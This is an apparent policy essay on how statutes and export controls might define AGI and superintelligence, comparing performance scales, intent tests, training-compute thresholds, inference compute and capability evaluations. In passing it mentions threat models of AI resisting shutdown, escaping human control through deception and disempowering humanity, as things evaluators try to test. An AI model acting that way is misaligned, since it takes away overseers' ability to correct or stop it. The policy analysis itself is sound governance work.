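In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, instead of a single threshold, that rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most of them. The scale continues through the 90th and 99th percentiles to "Superhuman", where the system outperforms everyone. They call a general system at this top level artificial superintelligence. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging and thought no system was yet a Competent AGI. A law that used the paper's definition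 to ban "AGI" without specifying a level would therefore have banned products already on sale. The paper also describes what a good set of tests would look like but doesn't supply one.

Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues came closest to a usable measure of AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, they divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories because they could not keep learning from experience.

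The equal weights make the score easy to compute, but a regulated company would contest that choice. A model could be far better than any human at mathematics and software and still miss the threshold because it cannot remember earlier conversations. Whether such a model is AGI may matter less to someone worried about cyberattacks than to psychologists. The paper distinguishes AGI from narrower dangers, such as an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen.

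In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The main bill on the subject sets a lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, counts a system as a superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it shows, or someone can easily modify it to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

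A system that only matches people would meet the sponsors' first test, so their "superintelligence" includes what most researchers call AGI. The phrase "a broad range" is weaker than "most" or "virtually every", and a lawyer could argue that today's leading models already qualify. The sponsors may not mind, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. But a company deciding whether it may train its next model could not tell from the first test whether that model would be covered. The second test describes the danger far better but is much harder to measure. Evaluators can check parts of it, such as whether a model resists shutdown or breaks into computers in a simulation, but they can't test all of it.

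| Definition | Can officials apply it before training? | Who would measure it? | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | The charter names nobody | Probably not, since much valuable work is physical and models still need supervision |
| Google DeepMind's levels | No | Evaluators, with tests that someone still has to write | Yes at the Emerging level; open to dispute at the Competent level |
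| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Evaluators, with the paper's ten groups of tests | Neither model in the paper did |
| Sanders and Casar, human-level test | No | A new federal agency | Arguably |
| Sanders and Casar, disempowerment test | No | A new federal agency | Nobody has shown that one does |

The answers in the first column are the same because each definition refers to performance. Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error quite well from its size and training compute, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will have. An export official deciding on a chip shipment would know less than the developer.

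### One model with two scores

Measuring a finished model is also difficult, because its score can depend on how the test is set up. On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in the other.

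The difference came from the "harness", the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and the higher score with a harness that included features designed by OpenAI. Those features manage the information available to the model during a long task.

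If a statute defined AGI as a score of at least 90 percent on this test, Astra would have both met and missed the definition on the same day, with the same weights, depending on the harness. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, but the higher score should matter more to someone worried about what the model can do in the world, because users will also run it with the best software they can find. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the Sanders and Casar definition would probably make the higher score count. A model's legal status could then change after release, when somebody writes a better harness.

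OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, even at 99.9 percent. This is reasonable, since learning the rules of unfamiliar puzzles is only one part of what people mean by general intelligence. But it would be awkward in court if the statute had relied on the test and the test's makers testified that passing it did not prove a system was AGI.

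A preventive control would also have failed because of the timing. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. An official who checked those results before approving a chip shipment that spring would have had little reason to think models were close to the threshold.

### Executive Order 14434 and the other "Super Intelligence"

The United States government has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use in law. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The name was already a term of art, as Croxton noted in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) for the magazine Defense One.

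The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" with the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Wiley's analysis on Mondaq summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets this definition, so a bill to ban "superintelligence" that borrowed it would ban nearly all modern software that learns from data.

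This could change, because the order also required the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. The new definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities of today's frontier systems, and Kratsios had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the definition of artificial intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), published the day after the deadline, covered the president's wish to make companies use the new name but mentioned no draft. Apparently none had become public by the start of December. Kratsios may still have delivered one, since Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public.

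Only Congress can change the statute, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November. A draft from the White House may therefore not pass. If Congress did adopt a definition based on frontier capabilities, drafters of export controls would finally have an official term for advanced AI, although researchers use the same term for something they regard as far more powerful.

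In the introduction to its remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule should make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train "advanced SI models", but it doesn't define the phrase there. The main licence requirement doesn't need a definition, because it doesn't depend on how good the customers' models are. WilmerHale notes that the rule also leaves "remote access" undefined, which is a bigger problem because a company has to know what that term means in order to comply.

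### Whether intent can be the trigger

If a definition based on performance would apply too late, a drafter might define the target by the developer's intent instead. A company knows what it is trying to build before it starts, so a control could at least apply in time if it required a licence for chips that a buyer will use "to develop AGI".

The main objection to defining the target by purpose is that a company can pursue superintelligence and ordinary commercial products through the same work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that the company was aiming for artificial superintelligence. Alibaba also uses its Qwen models for cloud customers and online shopping, and it doesn't do separate training runs for the two purposes. A single pre-trained model can serve both, and revenue from today's products helps pay for the next model. If an exporter asked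 what the chips were for, Alibaba could truthfully name either purpose, but only superintelligence would require a licence.

Developers can also change how they describe their goals. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta's goal was general intelligence, but by mid-2025 the company was talking about "personal superintelligence". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that he disliked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI". Neither company was trying to avoid a statute. If a licence depended on these words, companies would stop using them, and the public would know less about their plans. A company that sincerely wanted only a better coding assistant might also build something close to AGI without needing a licence.

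Supporters of an intent test can fairly reply that governments routinely prove intent from conduct. Weapons inspectors look at what an organisation buys, whom it hires, how much it spends and what its research plans contain. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and the types and quantities are consistent with that use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. If a small ink maker orders far more than it needs for ink, the quantity is evidence against its stated purpose.

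Leading AI developers leave a great deal of evidence of this sort. Their executives tell investors that they are building AGI, they raise sums that would be hard to justify for a modest product, and some have research programmes to automate AI research. A court could easily find that these companies intend to build AGI, even if they called it something else on their websites, because years of spending and internal plans would still be evidence of their intent.

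So an official can probably prove intent against the most prominent companies, but that proof would not let the official block only the AGI work. In the chemical case, the official can refuse the suspicious quantity and leave the ink maker enough for its ink. Nuclear inspectors have a similar physical sign, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while weapons normally use about 90. Nobody has identified an amount of computing power, or a kind of training, that makes sense for AGI but not for a very good commercial assistant, so a refusal would stop the assistant too. Someone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic may accept that, but then the control is a limit on large training runs or on particular companies, and the drafter would do better to write it that way.

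An intent test also makes exporters judge a buyer's purposes, which they are poorly placed to do. A distributor in Singapore cannot read a laboratory's research plans, and the "knowledge" standard gives it good reason to refuse doubtful customers or to ask for a signed statement that proves very little. A government with an intelligence service can collect the evidence itself and tell exporters whom not to supply. BIS did this in January 2025, when it added the Chinese developer Zhipu to its Entity List, a list of parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled items, on the ground that Zhipu's AI research was advancing China's military modernisation. Exporters could then check the list instead of judging Zhipu's purposes themselves, though Zhipu disputed the finding and has continued to release models.

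## Defining the target by training compute

A rule that restricts large training runs needs a size threshold, and most lawmakers have measured size by training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10²⁶, and the AI Diffusion Rule used the same figure for its control on model weights. California, New York and Illinois now use 10²⁶ as well, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, though California adds a revenue test for its strictest duties.

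Neither figure is a level at which models are known to become dangerous. When Biden signed his order in October 2023, no model on the market had been trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations, and the Center sees no strong technical basis for the number.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to estimate the compute for a large run in advance because it must buy or rent the chips. A compute threshold can therefore apply before the model exists, unlike the definitions of AGI based on performance.

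*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several other advantages. Compute is a single number, and a cloud company can check it from its own records without seeing the customer's data or model design. Developers can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because a smaller run with the same methods produces a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The paper estimated that renting chips for a 10²⁶-operation run would cost about $70 million, using an optimistic assumption about prices and excluding staff and experiments.

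The link between compute and capability comes from "scaling laws", regularities found in past training runs. As compute rises, a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Particular skills improve less regularly. Pistillo and others, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from marking that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. But a drafter worried about cyberattacks cares whether an attack works, so the jump matters even if a finer measure would smooth it out.

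Training compute is less directly related to risk than to capability, because risk also depends on who uses the model and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk.

### Estimating the compute of a run

In symbols, the earlier rule of thumb for pre-training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens,

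C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024, was trained with about this much compute.

Many newer models are "sparse", so N has to be the number of weights active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active weights, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the EU's line and also below the American one. Using all the weights by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, well over the EU's line. DeepSeek trained V3 further to build R1, the reasoning model that alarmed many people in Washington in January 2025.

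An official who doesn't know N or D can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run above takes 25 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips for 65 days. The sustained speed is the uncertain part. Chips in a large cluster often achieve less than half their advertised speed, so an estimate based on the advertised speed could easily be twice the true figure.

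An exporter can use the same method to work out the most training a buyer could do with an order of chips. At that speed, ten thousand chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. But the buyer might use them for many small runs or to answer customers' questions, and the exporter can't tell from the order how the chips will be used.

Developers often don't publish the figures that either method needs. To find models above 10²⁵, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, looked for models that scored about as well on tests as models known to be above that threshold, then estimated their compute. This is sensible for a research database, but a government would need better evidence to punish anyone.

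### What to count

The formula covers one pre-training run, but a developer does much more than that to produce a model. There is no agreed standard for what else to count in the total.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute used, and that outside companies fine-tune the same model too often for anyone to keep updating the count. EU lawmakers chose a broader total, and a recital to the AI Act includes all activities meant to improve the model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

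The 1 percent figure has not held up well, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect that growth to last much more than a year, but a rule that leaves out reinforcement learning may already miss a large part of the training.

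A rule that includes training on a model's own attempts at problems still has to specify which operations count. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active weight for each token, and training on it takes about six more. If a developer generates ten attempts at each problem and trains on the best one, generation takes about 20 operations per active weight for every 6 in training. A rule that counted only the training operations would miss about three quarters of the total.

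**Synthetic data.** Developers also use models to write training material for other models, and this can take more compute than the training itself. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. To choose a move, the program searched many moves ahead, calling its neural network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of that search directly. The stronger network improved the next search, and the cycle could be repeated. Ord thinks developers of language models might do something similar, in which case much of the compute would go into running models rather than adjusting their weights.

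In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and the new model gains much of the older model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A laboratory in China could in principle do this with an American model's outputs. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 dropped that coverage and adopted California's wording.

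Whether a model is covered can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 30 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a model with a trillion active weights.

| Activity | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| An earlier attempt, abandoned halfway | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens | 0.24 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
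| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the larger model on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

If only pre-training compute counts, the small model is below both thresholds. Adding the compute used to generate the synthetic data puts it over the EU threshold, and adding the larger model's own training puts it over the American one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training should count. Including it would reflect where the small model's skill came from, but it would also cover any modest phone model that learned from a very large one. The EU recital also leaves it unclear whether the synthetic data counts if a different company generated it.

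**Fine-tuning.** A similar problem arises when a company fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model. If the original training counts towards the company's total, a start-up that adapts a large model over a weekend exceeds the threshold. If it doesn't count, a foreign laboratory can start with a leading model and report almost no compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a compromise. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have been a "derivative" of the original. This works reasonably well for assigning safety duties, because the original developer still has them. It is less useful for export controls, where the government wants to restrict the foreign company doing the fine-tuning.

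**Failed runs and experiments.** Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. There is a good case for excluding experiments from a model's training compute, since their operations don't produce the finished weights. But a cloud company that measures chip-hours will count experiments and final runs together. If a customer buys enough chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations, the customer can say, perhaps truthfully, that no single model took more than 3 × 10²⁵.

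Loose counting rules also make the threshold easier to evade. A developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, declare the model finished, and continue training it as the fine-tuning of a "new" model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a proposal to monitor compute use below the threshold so that officials notice when a developer splits up a run.

### How a fixed line loses its meaning

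Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start takes

10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. If g is 3, the same capability needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. If g is 6, it needs about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A law with a fixed line at 10²⁶ would cover the first model and miss its equal two years later. At the faster rate, even the EU's line would miss it.

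Nobody knows g precisely. Pistillo and others cite research that found better algorithms were equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. Later estimates for language models are often around 3 times a year, and some are 6 or more. The estimates differ partly because they depend on the measure of performance, and progress on prediction error can look quite unlike progress on mathematics or programming. Leading developers also keep their methods secret. Post-training improvements add further gains, and Pistillo and others put those available when they wrote at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more training compute.

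Progress also doesn't happen at a steady rate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. OpenAI had not published training compute figures for them, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including programming. This would make GPT-5 the first GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it.

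Epoch AI attributes this to new reinforcement learning methods that made post-training far more productive. It roughly estimates that they let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but with competitors close behind, it didn't have time for the experiments this would have required.

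A control with a compute threshold between the two models would have covered the older, weaker one and missed GPT-5. Other leading models also used relatively little compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times more training compute than GPT-4 had. GPT-4 used roughly a fifth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so most of those models were probably below the threshold too. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most but didn't clearly beat its rivals. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to grow again with GPT-6, so compute and capability may since have become more closely linked again.

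Better methods let developers train some capable models with less compute than a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips and larger budgets lead more and more models to exceed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted over 200 models trained with more than 10²³ operations, up from only two in 2017. The number above 10²⁶ may grow in the same way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above that threshold. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

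Epoch AI's range around that projection runs from 61 models above 10²⁶ by 2030, if investment levels off and only one or two companies keep up with it, to 528, if investment surges and more companies compete. All these figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that are widely cited or lead the field, and they count a model and its post-trained variants once. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are therefore one model in this count, but a law that treated every released variant separately could cover many more. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the policy group Third Way, uses Epoch AI's figures for the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵, which at least 30 models had passed by June 2025 and about 357 may pass by 2030.

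A licensing office could examine three applications a year very carefully, but not two hundred, many of them for models that no longer stand out.

### Computing power used after training

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute when it runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. This does not add to the model's training compute.

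Ord offers a rule of thumb for how much this can help. On his reading of earlier research, multiplying the compute for a task by ten often improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by something between three and ten. He takes a middle value:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is given 10,000 times its usual compute on some task, this adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform roughly like a model trained with ten times the American threshold.

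That much computation may be practical for a user with only a few important problems. An ordinary 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Ten thousand times that is 2 × 10¹⁸, which a single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can do in under an hour and a half. A military office looking for flaws in one piece of software could run many such computations, but a company with millions of users couldn't offer them to everyone.

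Ord sets out the limits of this rule of thumb. Extra compute helps most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task has many steps. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times more compute. But developers have been raising that limit quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching a plateau.

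Ord sees a problem with adding inference to the threshold. Existing thresholds separate potentially dangerous models from the rest. If inference counted too, the same weights would be below the threshold for one user and above it for another, and a developer couldn't know the total when it released the model. He suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Officials would have to decide which models those are, and he concedes that the line would be less clear. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the recent literature as moving towards keeping training thresholds as a preliminary screen and adding separate rules for inference.

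Export controls can still affect a model that needs a lot of inference to perform well, because it also needs many chips, which the government can restrict. Ord points out that stolen or open weights would be worth less in that case, because the user would still have to pay for the computing power. But inference is easier than training to spread across several data centres, so it would be harder to detect by watching only the largest ones.

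### A first filter or a poor proxy

Most supporters of compute thresholds don't claim that the thresholds measure danger. Heim and Koessler want them to serve as a first filter. A company that crosses the threshold would have to notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine what else it must do. Heim and Koessler compare this with US environmental reviews, in which finding a contaminant at a certain concentration leads to a fuller study of the site. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and adds that a threshold needs a procedure for changing it.

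Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the approach in a 2024 paper. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute tracks risk at all and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the limited role they intend for thresholds.

Hooker seems closer to the truth about obsolescence. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, if at all, but new reasoning methods changed it substantially within a year. They had allowed for post-training gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute, and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for further gains. A tenfold saving is within what they planned for, but it used up the whole margin at once.

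Both sides agree that small specialised models can be dangerous. In a case cited by Pistillo and others, researchers had MegaSyn, a drug design program, search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this risk with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But Heim and Koessler doubt that compute predicts the abilities of specialised biology tools very well. These tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute that general models need, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories.

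Whether training compute is a good first filter depends on what happens to the models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties that officials can later lift, and that a more burdensome requirement needs a better measure or a higher threshold. Refusing an export licence is a heavy burden, since a foreign laboratory that can't get chips may lose a year or switch permanently to another supplier. By their reasoning, a compute threshold should decide who has to report a training run or apply for a licence, and officials should look at more than compute before they refuse one. The EU already lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, and an export rule could do the same through case-by-case review.

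Someone who wants to prevent AGI altogether will find this too weak, because a test after training comes too late if the trained model is itself the danger. That is why some treaty drafts cap compute outright. A cap would have to be low enough to account for better algorithms and heavy inference, and it would then stop a lot of harmless work. Better measurement of compute won't settle whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how likely and how bad one thinks the danger is.

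### Lowering, indexing or revising the line

The obvious response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold as they improve. Three years after a threshold is set at 10²⁶, the equivalent would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ if g is 3 and about 4.6 × 10²³ if g is 6. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, and the lower one would cover many ordinary models. Each year the threshold would cover more companies, and more of them would be small.

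Heim and Koessler also warn against lowering the threshold automatically. Society may learn to cope with a given capability, for example because defenders use the same models to repair their software. Experience may also show that models of a certain size are harmless, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall.

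A drafter could instead write the adjustment into the definition by using "effective compute", which is the training compute that would have been needed to reach a model's performance with the methods of a chosen year. An early version of SB 1047 did something like this by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This addresses the right problem, but someone has to measure performance, and reliable figures are available only after training. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute until there is a standard way to calculate it.

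**Tying the threshold to the largest model.** A relative threshold rises as the leading developers train with more compute. It could cover any model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, or a fixed number of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses the second method for research, defining frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable. Epoch AI found a historical median of three notable models a year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and projected about 11 in 2030.

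A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run rises as that run grows, but a model doesn't become safer because someone else trains a larger one. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, the threshold reaches 1.25 × 10²⁷ after two years. A laboratory could then repeat a 10²⁶-operation run that the rule used to cover, using less than a tenth of the new threshold. With better algorithms, the repeated run would also produce a stronger model than the original.

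A threshold set relative to the largest training run might suit a government that wants to keep a technological lead, since such a government cares about which developers are catching up with the best. It is much less suited to a government worried about weapons. The largest run may also be secret, so a company couldn't be sure where the threshold was, and one enormous, wasteful run would raise it for everybody.

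**Letting an agency revise it.** The third approach starts with a fixed number and lets an agency change it. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, and California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment. An agency can consider several things at once, such as new test results and the number of companies affected, and it can raise or lower the threshold.

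A regulator that can change its threshold may not do so, however. The EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ in August 2026, more than two years after lawmakers adopted it. Pistillo and others cite a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so, and a drafter could set such an interval. Pistillo and others also suggest that Congress authorise agencies to change the number first and take comments afterwards. BIS already works this way on export controls, so it could revise a compute threshold faster than most regulators.

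For an export control, this is probably the best of the three, because nobody can yet write a formula that tracks algorithms, inference and the defences against misuse, but it leaves companies less certain about the future. A large training run can last for months, so a rule that lowers the threshold should specify what happens to a developer that began its run lawfully and would cross the new threshold before finishing.

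## Defining the target by capability or by developer

A drafter who distrusts training compute as a threshold can define the target by what a model can do or by which company is building it. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but officials can't apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer test can apply before a training run starts, and exporters already check who their customers are. But a company's size or nationality is only indirect evidence of what it is building.

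### Writing a capability test

Executive Order 14110 contained a capability definition as well as its better-known compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the definition covered models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with these abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The order gave no way to measure these abilities, so in practice the compute threshold determined which companies had to report.

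AI developers have written more specific thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more expert teams make new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

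If BIS required a licence to export the weights of any model that meets CB-1, it would need an evaluation to determine which models do. A written exam in virology is cheap and easy to repeat, but a model might pass it and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. A controlled trial tests that ability more directly. One group of beginners attempts harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help, another group attempts them with only the internet, and the evaluators compare their success. The trial can take months, and the developer may have a newer model by the time it ends.

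BIS would then have to set a minimum score for "significantly help." If 10 of 100 beginners succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the model may have raised the success rate by half, or the difference may be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the evaluators would need nearly 700 people in each group. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also needs a threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, which a good coding assistant already does to some degree.

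Someone also has to run the test, and the developers, who know their models best, have an interest in the result. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) recommends independent evaluators with no financial stake in the developer, but concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. It also warns that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI prefers a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. A government tester has an advantage on weapons because it can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge.

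Some proposals leave much of the definition to the developer. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. The advocacy group ARI objects in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. A threshold that officials set but don't publish is no better for a company trying to comply. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on "unspecified criteria".

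The last step is to decide what happens when a model meets the threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The FRONTIER Act would go further in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an evaluator who finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. An export rule could be milder, for example by requiring a licence to send the weights abroad while leaving domestic use unrestricted.

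These emergency powers depend on risk as well as capability. A model may be able to help make a weapon but pose little risk because its safeguards work. The distinction between capability and risk is useful for a service the developer runs itself, but much less so for exported weights, since the recipient can often remove the safeguards with further training.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts that Anthropic received a letter in June 2026 after concern grew about its models' cyber abilities. The Act might prevent another letter like that, but BIS could still argue that it was restricting exports for some other reason.

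### Whether the score can be trusted

Capability tests go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, lasted only six months with the more favourable harness. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest, and officials must either control them all or write a harder test. US export controls had the same problem in the 1990s, when they defined supercomputers by theoretical speed. *Legal Considerations* recounts how the Clinton administration had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary computers caught up. The measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

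The Center for Data Innovation recommends that Congress direct CAISI to maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The updates would help with outdated tests, but a developer might start training under one version of the definition and finish under another.

The set-up also matters, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A foreign recipient of the weights can use a better harness and also fine-tune the model for the task.

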